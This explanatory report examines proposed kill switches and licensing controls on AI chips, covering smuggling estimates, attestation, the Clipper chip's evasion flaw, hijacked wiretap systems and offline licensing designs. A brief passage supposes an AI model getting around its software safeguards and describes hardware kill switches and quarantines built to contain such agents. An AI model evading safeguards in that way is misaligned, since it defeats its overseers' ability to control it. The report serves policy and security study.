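# Kill Switches and On-Chip Controls for AI Chips: The Security and Civil-Liberties Objections and the Replies

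## What on-chip governance is and which chip features it relies on

An on-chip governance mechanism is a feature in a chip, or in its firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages its hardware), that lets an outside party check or limit how the owner uses the chip. Policy researchers also call it a hardware-enabled mechanism. The mildest versions would report where a chip is. The strongest would work as a kill switch, which here means any mechanism that lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working, by sending a command or withholding permission. Some policy researchers and US lawmakers want such features in the chips that train and run AI models. Security researchers, chip companies and civil-liberties advocates object that the features are backdoors, which let someone other than the owner bypass a system's protections, and that attackers and governments would misuse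 them.

The chips in question are AI accelerators, processors that perform many of an AI model's multiplications at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google has its own design, the TPU, and Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that accelerators made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A few companies dominate the supply: Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML in manufacturing equipment. This concentration is much of the appeal of hardware as a place to put rules. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a leading model may need more than 100,000 physical chips, which its developer has to get from a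 supplier.

### Why governments want controls on the chips

Smuggling is the most pressing reason for on-chip governance. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Exporters check each buyer against an official blacklist, but after the sale nobody can reliably tell who holds the chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

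The scale of this diversion is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were newer, faster models. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which gives about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

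The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share some sources, and the detection rate is a guess that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. An older estimate from CNAS (2025) had a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, not far from Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year.

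Nvidia long played down chip smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI total but about a third of China's.

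Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which has generally been legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A location check could expose a smuggled chip but would not flag a rented one. Grunewald's main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had to send people to count the chips, and in a late 2025 audit it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

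A second reason is to protect against theft. A stolen chip is worth less if it will not run for the thief; CNAS points to Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that helps deter theft. Spies can also copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between accelerators could protect weights during training, and that the same equipment could show an inspector how many chips an operator has connected.

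The third, longer-term reason is to verify agreements between states. If states agree to limit the training of powerful models, each will want to know that the others are complying, because without that assurance each has a motive to race ahead. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, finds that checking AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme it outlines would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a jointly verified data centre for computations that must stay private.

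### How a chip proves what it is running

All of these aims rely on digital signatures. The signer generates a pair of mathematically related keys, which are very large numbers, then keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a short fingerprint, *h(m)*, and then a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *h(m)*). Anyone can run Verify(public key, *h(m)*, *s*), which returns yes or no. Changing a single character of the message changes the fingerprint, so verification fails. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computation.

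Suppose a US company designs an accelerator and sells it to a cloud provider in Malaysia. When the provider switches the chip on, it first runs code from memory that the factory fixed in the silicon and nobody can rewrite. That memory also holds the designer's public key or a fingerprint of it. The code and key form the root of trust, which the chip relies on to check everything else it loads. The code reads the firmware from ordinary storage, computes its fingerprint and uses that to check the designer's signature. If the check fails, the chip does not start. The provider owns the storage and can put its own firmware there, but it cannot produce a valid signature for that firmware without the designer's private key.

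The designer signed the old firmware too, so if version 8 repairs a security flaw in version 7, an attacker could bring the flaw back by reinstalling version 7. To prevent this, the chip keeps a counter that can only go up, for instance a row of microscopic fuses that it burns one at a time. Once version 8 is installed, the counter stands at 8 and the start-up code rejects any lower version. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides which versions can run, including which ones the owner has to give up.

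So far the chip has checked its software, but nobody outside can confirm this. To make that possible, the factory gives each chip a unique private key that ordinary software cannot read, and the designer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to that chip. To check the machine, the designer's compliance office in California sends a random number. The chip takes the fingerprint of its running firmware and uses its private key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The result is an attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the software it is running. The office checks the certificate, the signature and the fingerprint. It also checks that the reply contains the random number it sent, which shows that the reply is not a copy of an earlier one.

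From this exchange the office learns that a genuine chip with a known serial number is currently running version 8, but not whether the chip is still in Malaysia, who is renting it, or what model it is training. The office would need further equipment to learn those things, such as timed signals to locate the chip, meters to measure how much computation it does, or a secure enclave, which is an isolated part of the processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. The arrangement also works only while both private keys stay secret. Anyone who extracted the device key could answer the office's questions from a different computer.

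Much of this is already in everyday use. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, Google to check that the chips in its data centres are sound, and game companies to catch cheats. But CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) concedes that commercial versions do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. On-chip governance would have to, because a smuggler's customer would be that kind of attacker. The paper proposes tamper-evident devices, on which interference leaves a lasting mark for an inspector to find, and later tamper-proof ones.

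### What the proposals would do to the owner

The proposals differ most in whether they can report on the Malaysian provider's chip, limit it or stop it.

| Effect on the owner | Mechanism | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Location check | Servers at known places time the chip's reply to a signal, and the delay sets a maximum distance |
| Report | Workload statement | The chip signs a statement of how much computation it has done, or on what data |
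| Limit | Bandwidth cap | The chip exchanges data at high speed with only a certain number of other chips |
| Limit | Fixed set | The seller supplies chips as a closed group that cannot join a larger cluster |
| Limit | Speed cap | The chip runs below its full speed under conditions that an outside party sets |
| Stop | Offline licence | The chip runs only while it holds an unused, digitally signed licence |
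| Stop | Remote command | An outside party sends an instruction that disables the chip |

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Nvidia already offers customers a form of reporting through Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that monitors the health of GPUs and verifies their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for US export audits. The tool covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, a small share of the world stock, which Epoch AI's figures imply was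 some 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Training one of the largest models takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so a cap on fast connections would rule out such a run while still allowing smaller jobs. A licence goes further. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it computes, and slows down or turns off when the licensed amount is gone. The authoriser, which might be the manufacturer or a regulator, holds the signing keys and issues licences.

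*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* divides these controls into two classes, oversight and rule enforcement, and puts both bandwidth caps and licences in the second. Separating caps from licences is more useful here because errors affect the owner very differently. A wrong location report leads to a letter from an official, a wrong cap slows the work, and a wrong stop leaves a data centre idle. The categories still overlap. CNAS would let the exporter update the bandwidth cap after the sale, and a cap that someone can tighten remotely could come close to a kill switch. O'Gara and colleagues also combine reports with stops, imagining location checks that lead to deactivation when a chip is found in a prohibited country.

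### The 2024 reports and the parties to the dispute

In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of powerful models and raised the possibility of exempting chips that had them from export controls. Two reports in January 2024 then shaped the debate. The first, from CNAS, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and, where the rules required one, its operating licence were valid and up to date. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), published ten days later by the research institute RAND, proposed two mechanisms that could limit the uses of US-designed high-performance chips. It also examined how attackers might compromise these mechanisms and what protections could help.

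The governance researchers who wrote these reports, and others at places such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mostly regard on-chip features as a possible alternative to blunter export bans. The center assessed location checks in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). Security researchers study how such features break, and while some of them oppose the idea, others work on it. The workshop behind O'Gara and colleagues' paper brought hardware-security specialists together with policy people, and the paper lists resistance to tampering by states as an open problem. It also acknowledges civil-liberties advocates' main worry, that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

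Nvidia matters most among chip companies because it would have to build the features and sell chips that contain them. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at Nvidia customer International Computer Concepts, which supplies servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its own customers get approval for GPUs.

The US Commerce Department writes and enforces the chip export rules, and in November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" before export. Selling export-controlled accelerators is not a crime in China, but the country's Cyberspace Administration has called some US graphics processors a security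 risk and has sought answers about American backdoors in the chips, according to Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025).

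## The backdoor argument and the Clipper chip precedent

Opponents who call on-chip governance a backdoor usually cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for wiretaps that the US government announced in 1993. They argue that a control a third party can use gives that party privileged access to the owner's machine, and that nobody can guarantee only the right party will ever use this access. A hardware flaw that let someone else in would be hard to repair, they add, and because hospitals, banks and armies buy the same chips as smugglers' customers, the control would endanger all of them.

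### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of the backdoor argument is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published in August 2025. Reber called a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and likened it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also listed systems that run on Nvidia's chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest here. Today's General Counsel's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusation of Hidden Controls* reports that Chinese authorities had recently questioned the company about tracking functions in its H20 chips, so Reber was probably writing for Chinese buyers as well as American lawmakers.

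Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made a similar case against the Chip Security Act. He warned that attackers could use a location-checking mechanism to find chips in sensitive government systems, or to break in and disable them. He also wrote that the licences and connection limits in the January 2024 reports from RAND and CNAS could amount to a backdoor that an attacker might use to make all US-made semiconductors useless.

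The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is a nonprofit in the US tax category for business associations, and it hosts several industry coalitions. Intelligent CIO's *New coalition launches to address network infrastructure threats* lists the chip makers Intel and Broadcom, but not Nvidia, among the founders of one of them, the Network Resilience Coalition. Companies that sell security products founded another, the Cybersecurity Coalition, according to a 2026 announcement by its new member Veeam. In July 2025 the Cybersecurity Coalition joined chip-industry associations in asking a House committee to consider alternatives to the bill. Reber and O'Grady both work for bodies whose owners or partners include companies that would lose money because of the rules, so their technical claims deserve checking one at a time.

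### How well the premises hold

A third party's control over a chip is clearly privileged access, but owners of AI chips are already subject to a good deal of it. For example, the designer holds a signing key, and a thief who stole it could sign firmware that disables the chip. The question is how much a new control would add to this risk. An owner can usually test a firmware update on a few machines before installing it on the rest, but would have no such chance to test a remote stop command before it took effect.

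Opponents are right that nobody can guarantee that only the authorized party will use built-in access. The same is true of firmware signing, which the industry relies on anyway. To show that such access should not exist because it might fail, opponents need some estimate of how often it fails and how much damage follows. The cases below show that it does fail, but they do not give a rate. Most countries' phone networks have wiretap functions and few hijackings of them are known, but others may have gone undetected.

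A flaw in a chip's silicon is harder to repair than one in its replaceable firmware. Manufacturers contained Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, largely with software and firmware updates, some of which slowed the machines down, and a full fix required new chips. Reber cites the two flaws as dangers that governments and industry moved quickly to eliminate, which overstates how completely the updates fixed them. O'Grady reasonably worries that if Congress updates its rules every few years, older chips could stay in service with old, vulnerable mechanisms that security teams still have to maintain.

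The conclusion that every user is in danger also assumes that every user's chip has the mechanism. CNAS would put operating licences mainly on the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already cover, which would exclude most of the scanners and game consoles on Reber's list. American and allied data centres would still have the mechanism if manufacturers sold one design everywhere, as O'Grady expects. An attacker might then be able to disable much of a country's AI hardware at once.

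### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary phone line. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and persuaded AT&T to adopt it. Matt Blaze, who was a young cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011). He learned of his employer's part in the scheme from the *New York Times*.

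The scheme was called key escrow, because the government would hold copies of the keys in reserve. When two Clipper phones started a call, they agreed on a session key, an 80-bit secret number that encrypted that call alone. The sending chip then had to transmit a block of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number computed from other data so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the session key with a unit key that was unique to it, and then encrypted the whole block with a family key that all Clipper chips shared:

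field = E(family key, [serial number, E(unit key, session key), checksum])

To listen to a call, police would record it along with the field, then use the family key to decrypt the field and read the serial number. With legal authorisation, they would take this number to two federal agencies, each of which held half of every unit key so that neither could listen on its own. Combining the halves gave police the unit key, which they could use to decrypt the session key and then the call.

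To make callers send the field, the scheme's designers built the receiving chip so that it would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could only test the checksum and could not verify that the session key inside the field was the real one.

### What Blaze showed in 1994

The NSA lent Blaze a plug-in card built around Capstone, a close relative of Clipper, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Blaze (1994) reports in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the 16-bit checksum was too short. It has only 65,536 possible values, so a block of random bits passes the test about once in that many tries. A sender could use the card itself to search for a block that passed. The receiving chip would accept this block and decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the field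 would find a meaningless serial number and key.

Each try took 38 milliseconds, so the search took about 42 minutes on average. With 60 cards it would have taken less than 45 seconds. Blaze used this method to build a working file-encryption program that evaded escrow. He needed a card that the government planned to sell off the shelf, an ordinary workstation and some software, but did not have to open the chip or break its cipher. The method was too slow for phone calls, which he thought were probably the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence, but fast enough for stored files and email. Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow could do so more easily by setting up their software so that it never sent the field between them.

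The flaw Blaze found let users block government access to their communications. He stated that none of his methods would let an attacker read encrypted traffic, and that they might even make users safer by removing the access field as a point of attack. O'Grady is therefore wrong to write that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor." Reber's claim that malicious parties could tamper with the software is closer to the truth but still misleading, because the people tampering would have been users changing programs on their own computers.

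The government made the same point at the time. *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994 by NIST, the US standards agency, quotes Blaze's assurance that the communicating parties lost no security. (It also quotes a search time of 28 minutes, from his May draft.) NIST maintained that government researchers had known users could nullify the feature and had accepted this because doing so would take substantial time and trouble, and anyone so determined could use another encryption device. That answer is fair for ordinary callers but weak for criminals, who were the reason for the scheme. It would be weaker still for AI chips, because a smuggler with thousands of them has a great deal to gain from one good method of evasion.

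Blaze expected such methods to spread because building the altered software took expertise, but installing a copy would take almost none. He cited pirate television decoders and copied PC programs as examples of how quickly this happens. Security researchers call this a class break, in which one flaw defeats every device of the same design with little extra effort. Clipper is good evidence that a hardware control's own users can defeat it this way. The checksum was not the only weakness. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung carried out other attacks on Clipper and on several rival escrow designs.

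Clipper also posed a real danger to users, unrelated to the 1994 flaw. The two agencies would have held a growing database of unit keys, and anyone who stole both halves could have read every Clipper user's traffic. Blaze lists this first among the fundamental problems that he thinks would have made key escrow fail even with a sound checksum. Only AT&T brought a full product to market, so nobody learned whether the agencies could have kept the database safe.

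Cost was the other problem. By the 1990s programmers could add encryption to a product for almost nothing, while Clipper required a special chip, and AT&T's device sold for over $1,000. The government treated strong encryption as a munition that companies could not export without a licence, but as an inducement it promised to let them export Clipper products freely. The Commerce Department's 2023 idea of exempting AI chips with built-in controls from export rules offers much the same bargain. It might work better for AI chips, because no free software can replace an AI accelerator, and a buyer who dislikes the controls would have to find another chip supplier.

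### When intruders took over lawful access

Opponents have better cases than Clipper to show that outsiders can get in through a backdoor. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs one from Greece using parliamentary testimony and technical documents. Phone switches commonly include software that copies a suspect's calls to the police. Vodafone Greece received this software in early 2003 in an upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson. But it had not bought the companion program that staff use to set up authorised taps. That program also keeps a list of authorised taps, which auditors can compare with the taps actually running.

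In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on Vodafone's switches and used the dormant wiretap functions to copy calls to phones they controlled. They listened in on about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, several ministers and an employee of the US embassy. Their software altered 29 blocks of the switches' code and hid itself from the lists technicians would consult. It was discovered only after a fault in January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed at once, which probably warned the intruders. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

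The attack required rare knowledge of Ericsson's system and perhaps an insider. It also depended on neglect. Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze saw the affair as evidence that wiretap interfaces become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, another cryptographer, agreed but also stressed logging and process, both of which Spinellis found severely lacking. Better records might have exposed the taps within weeks. Even so, the intruders relied on wiretap functions built into Ericsson's switches, so Vodafone was exposed to attack through a feature it did not use.

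The second case concerns Juniper Networks, whose NetScreen devices encrypt traffic between offices. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) traced the problem to the random-number generator, Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict. Dual EC computes them from two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. It is impractical to work out from *P* and *Q* the number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. But whoever chooses *Q* can do so in a way that gives them *d*, and can then use a short stretch of the generator's output to predict all the numbers that follow.

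Juniper had picked its own *Q* and had assured customers in 2013 that a second generator hid the output of Dual EC, but a programming error prevented this. The intruders only had to replace a few constants, including *Q*, to decrypt customers' traffic. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by putting their own *Q* into a real device and decrypting its connections. Juniper issued a repaired version but declined to say more about the intrusion.

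It isn't publicly known whether anyone held *d*, the secret number for Juniper's original *Q*, so this may not have been a lawful-access system. Checkoway and colleagues argue that it still worked like one, with *Q* as the lock and *d* as the key, and that the intruders changed the lock. In an AI chip, the equivalent of *Q* would be the authoriser's public key. An attacker who replaced it could sign licences or stop commands that the chip would obey. This would be harder than changing *Q* in ScreenOS, because a well-designed chip stores the public key in memory that can't be rewritten. The researchers' ScreenOS test device accepted altered firmware without a valid signature because it had no signing certificate installed.

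The Salt Typhoon intrusions are the most recent case. In autumn 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into several American telephone companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had copied call records and some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. This shows how much a foreign intelligence service values wiretap systems, since a list of wiretaps can reveal which of its spies the other side has noticed. It is less clear that the hackers got in through those systems.

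Cryptographers had long predicted this kind of trouble. In 1997 Harold Abelson and ten colleagues, Blaze among them, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that a system with government access would always be less secure and more expensive than the same system without it. In 2015, when police were again asking for what officials call exceptional access, the same eleven and four others gave three main reasons against it in *Keys Under Doormats*. First, good systems throw away each session key after use so that someone who later steals a key can't read past messages, and guaranteed access would remove that protection. Second, the extra machinery would make systems more complex and so more likely to have flaws. Third, whoever held the access keys would become a target for capable attackers.

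### Whether a documented control is a backdoor

Supporters of location checks reply that the checks are not backdoors. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill of that name, defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access". The group argues that location software would be transparent and under the owner's control, and would use existing channels for managing chips. It says the software would reveal roughly where a chip was but nothing about the work it was doing.

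The group's definition does not fit its own usage, because the group also calls Clipper a backdoor. Clipper's cipher was classified, but the government announced the wiretap access along with the chip. The Greek wiretap functions were documented too, and Ericsson had told Vodafone that the upgrade included them. Publishing a design lets independent researchers look for flaws and shows owners what to monitor, but it does not stop a thief with the right key or an authoriser who abuses a publicly known power.

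Some supporters of a kill switch compare it to the functions that find or erase a lost phone. Reber replies that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." CAIS Action Fund quotes this sentence in defence of location checks but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because a legally required check is not optional, even if the owner runs the software. Nvidia has since moved away from Reber's position by making Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds under its November rule.

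According to NVIDIA (2026), the company also introduced a hardware quarantine for AI agents in September 2026, which runs on a separate processor that an agent can't reach and can contain the agent within milliseconds. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) makes clear that the organisation running the agents controls this switch. The quarantine therefore passes Reber's test of user control, which suggests that his real objection is to a switch that someone else controls.

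What a mechanism can do, who can trigger it, and whether the owner can see it happen and refuse matter more than whether it counts as a backdoor. A location check that the owner can inspect and block would do little harm if someone misused it, beyond revealing where some chips are. A stop command that the owner can't foresee or refuse would be dangerous even if every detail of it were public. CNAS proposed its operating licence openly, comparing it to the product keys that unlock commercial software, so the charge of secrecy fails. But a buyer would still want to know who could withhold the licence.

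### From reading secrets to switching machines off

Clipper, the Greek wiretaps and Juniper all concern access to communications, so part of the cryptographers' case does not apply to a kill switch. A stop command exposes no messages, which removes the objection about session keys. The authoriser would need a private signing key rather than a database of users' secrets, and it could keep that key in a vault if it expected to use the switch only in rare emergencies. Wiretap systems cannot work this way because police use them constantly. American courts authorised 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, according to the official count that Blaze cites. Chip licences that expire every few weeks would lose much of this advantage, because the authoriser would have to sign new ones for a very large number of chips.

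An attack that stopped chips would also be easier to notice than a wiretap. The Greek intruders listened undetected for months, and what they heard could not be made secret again. A data centre's operator would notice within minutes that its chips had stopped, and might be able to restart them. But a single forged command could stop many machines at once, while eavesdroppers have to pick targets and sift what they collect. The harm a thief could do with a stolen signing key depends on the design. A key for offline licences would only let the thief keep chips running against the authoriser's wishes, while a key for remote stop commands would let the thief shut down other people's chips.

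The objections about complexity and tempting targets apply to both kinds of system, as does the weakness Blaze exposed. Blaze observed that the wiretapper is not present when two people communicate and must rely on the sealed chip alone to enforce its interests. The authoriser of an AI chip would be in the same position, and the chip might also be in a hostile country, where its owner could take it apart.

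Blaze also considered how the government might have strengthened Clipper. A 32- or 64-bit checksum would have made the search infeasible but required re-engineering much of the system. Slowing the test to two seconds would have annoyed honest users and made evasion take only about fifty times longer. He also discussed a chip that would destroy itself after receiving too many invalid fields, but warned that it would be hard to engineer reliably. Anyone who could inject noise into a user's line could also have triggered the self-destruction. Designers of AI chips face a similar choice. If a chip keeps working when it cannot reach its authoriser (fail-open), a smuggler can evade the control by cutting the connection. If it stops (fail-closed), an attacker can disable an honest owner's chip the same way, without stealing any key.

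## Offline licensing: how a chip is made to stop without a valid licence

Offline licensing is the most detailed proposal so far for a kill switch on AI chips. The chip stops when its signed licence runs out, so a smuggler gains nothing by taking it offline. James Petrie, who co-authored O'Gara's paper and is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, developed the outlines in the CNAS and RAND reports into two designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could send out as a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a stronger version that manufacturers would build into the silicon.

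### Why proponents would withhold permission

Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip if its holder keeps it off the internet and behind walls that block radio signals, especially without knowing where it is. Under his alternative, the chip runs only while it has a valid licence, in the way that some trains move only while the driver keeps pressing a pedal. The authoriser can then stop a missing chip without contacting it, by no longer signing licences for it.

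In CNAS's example, a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company. With offline licensing, those chips would have stopped working in China unless the shell company had kept applying for licences. Petrie notes that the authoriser could refuse as soon as an inspection found chips missing, but the smuggler in this example fooled the inspectors. A licence is a small file that anyone can email, so a shell company that still looked legitimate could forward its licences to China, and nothing in them would reveal where the chips were. Offline licensing therefore still depends on somebody noticing that the chips are missing.

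Stop commands make more sense when the operator wants them to arrive. In a Princeton thesis, Forzani (2026) describes a kill switch for a data centre whose AI model might get around its software safeguards. A trusted monitor outside the system sends a 64-byte encrypted message, and a hardware module then disables the GPU or slows it down. Unlike a smuggler, the data centre's operator has no reason to block the message.

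Licensing burdens honest owners more than a stop command does. A stop command affects only the chips that somebody wants to stop, whereas licensing requires every chip to receive new licences throughout its working life. An outage or a lost signing key could therefore stop chips that nobody meant to stop.

### From request to shutdown

The protocol is simplest in Petrie's 2025 design. Suppose the Malaysian cloud provider from the earlier example switches its chip on.

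1. The chip generates a nonce, *n*, which is a random number that it will use only once.
2. The provider sends *n* to the authoriser, over the internet or, if the data centre has no outside connection, on a storage device.
3. If the authoriser approves, it computes *s* = Sign(authoriser's private key, *h(n)*) and returns *s* as the licence.
4. The chip runs Verify(authoriser's public key, *h(n)*, *s*). If the answer is yes, it adds a fixed amount, *L*, to its allowance, *A*.
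5. The chip subtracts 1 from *A* for every operation it performs. When *A* reaches zero, it stops and needs a new licence.

The allowance is zero whenever the power comes on, so a new chip does no work until its first licence arrives. The provider carries messages between the chip and the authoriser but cannot forge a licence, because only the authoriser has the private key. It also cannot reuse a licence, because each request from the chip has a different nonce.

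*L* determines how quickly the authoriser can stop a chip. If a licence lasts a week, a chip can run for up to a week after the authoriser decides to stop it. Shorter licences reduce this delay but leave an honest owner less time to repair a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to find another way to deliver new ones.

### What a licence could measure

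RAND's version, which O'Gara and colleagues also adopt, has three parts: a licence, a meter that tracks how much of the licence the chip has used, and throttling when the licence runs out. The meter could count multiplications, data moving to and from memory, data passing between chips, electricity or simply time. Metering only the traffic between chips would mainly burden large training runs, as a bandwidth cap would, while metering time would affect every user equally.

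Throttling might slow only memory transfers, or it might slow the whole chip. In RAND's scheme, a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1% of its computing performance. A smuggler would then need a hundred such chips to do the work of one licensed chip, which for a regulator is almost as good as stopping them completely.

Intel already sells licences that control hardware. Through Intel On Demand, customers pay to unlock functions built into their processors. This shows that a large chip company can run such a system commercially. It is weaker evidence that the licensing would be secure against smuggling, because a smuggler's customer would gain a chip it cannot legally buy, while a business that cheated Intel would save only a fee and risk a lawsuit.

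### The firmware version

Petrie's 2024 design meters clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every chip can count them, and they track how long the chip has been in use. He wanted only to turn chips on or off, so he didn't need to distinguish one kind of work from another. His example licence covers 10^15 cycles, or a little under a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

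When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence and makes four checks. The licence must name this chip, so that an owner cannot run thousands of chips on one licence. The licence's serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. The allowance must be sensible, for instance not negative. The signature must match the authoriser's public key, which is part of the firmware and so is protected by the manufacturer's signature. If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's serial number and starts counting down the allowance. Otherwise, it reports an error and does not compute.

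Because serial numbers replace the nonce here, the provider can store several licences in advance. This keeps the chips running through a break in communication, but it also lets an owner stockpile licences before an expected shutdown. Petrie proposes that the authoriser require an attestation that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

The design needs three security features, which Petrie describes as relatively common. The chip must verify the signature on its firmware, refuse to go back to older versions, and have some memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily alter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists the first two. Petrie infers the third because the chip has to store its minimum firmware version somewhere. He could not tell how much of this memory was free, but guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits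 in the form of microscopic fuses.

That guess affects how short each licence can be. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 licences, or one every 18 days over five years. With 20 fuses, each licence would have to last three months, which is far too long for an emergency stop. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence. A provider that restarted its machines every week would use all 100 fuses in about two years. Petrie's fallback for chips without enough memory is to have them send a new random request each time they start, much as in his later design.

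Petrie wrote in April 2024 that existing chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. He compared the job with the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, and thought licensing would probably be simpler because the firmware would not have to detect mining. He said these were rough estimates, made without access to the chips' internal designs. More than two years later, Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, reported that enforcement mechanisms of this kind remained largely policy proposals. This suggests that engineering time was not the main obstacle, though it does not refute Petrie's estimate, which was about how fast a willing manufacturer could move.

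One admitted weakness of the firmware version is that it does not protect against hardware tampering, perhaps by interfering with the signals that the meter counts or with the mechanism that halts the chip. RAND suggested taking several readings and comparing them, and Petrie adds that a mismatch would have to penalise the owner, for example through the loss of the rest of the licence. He expects many of these attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

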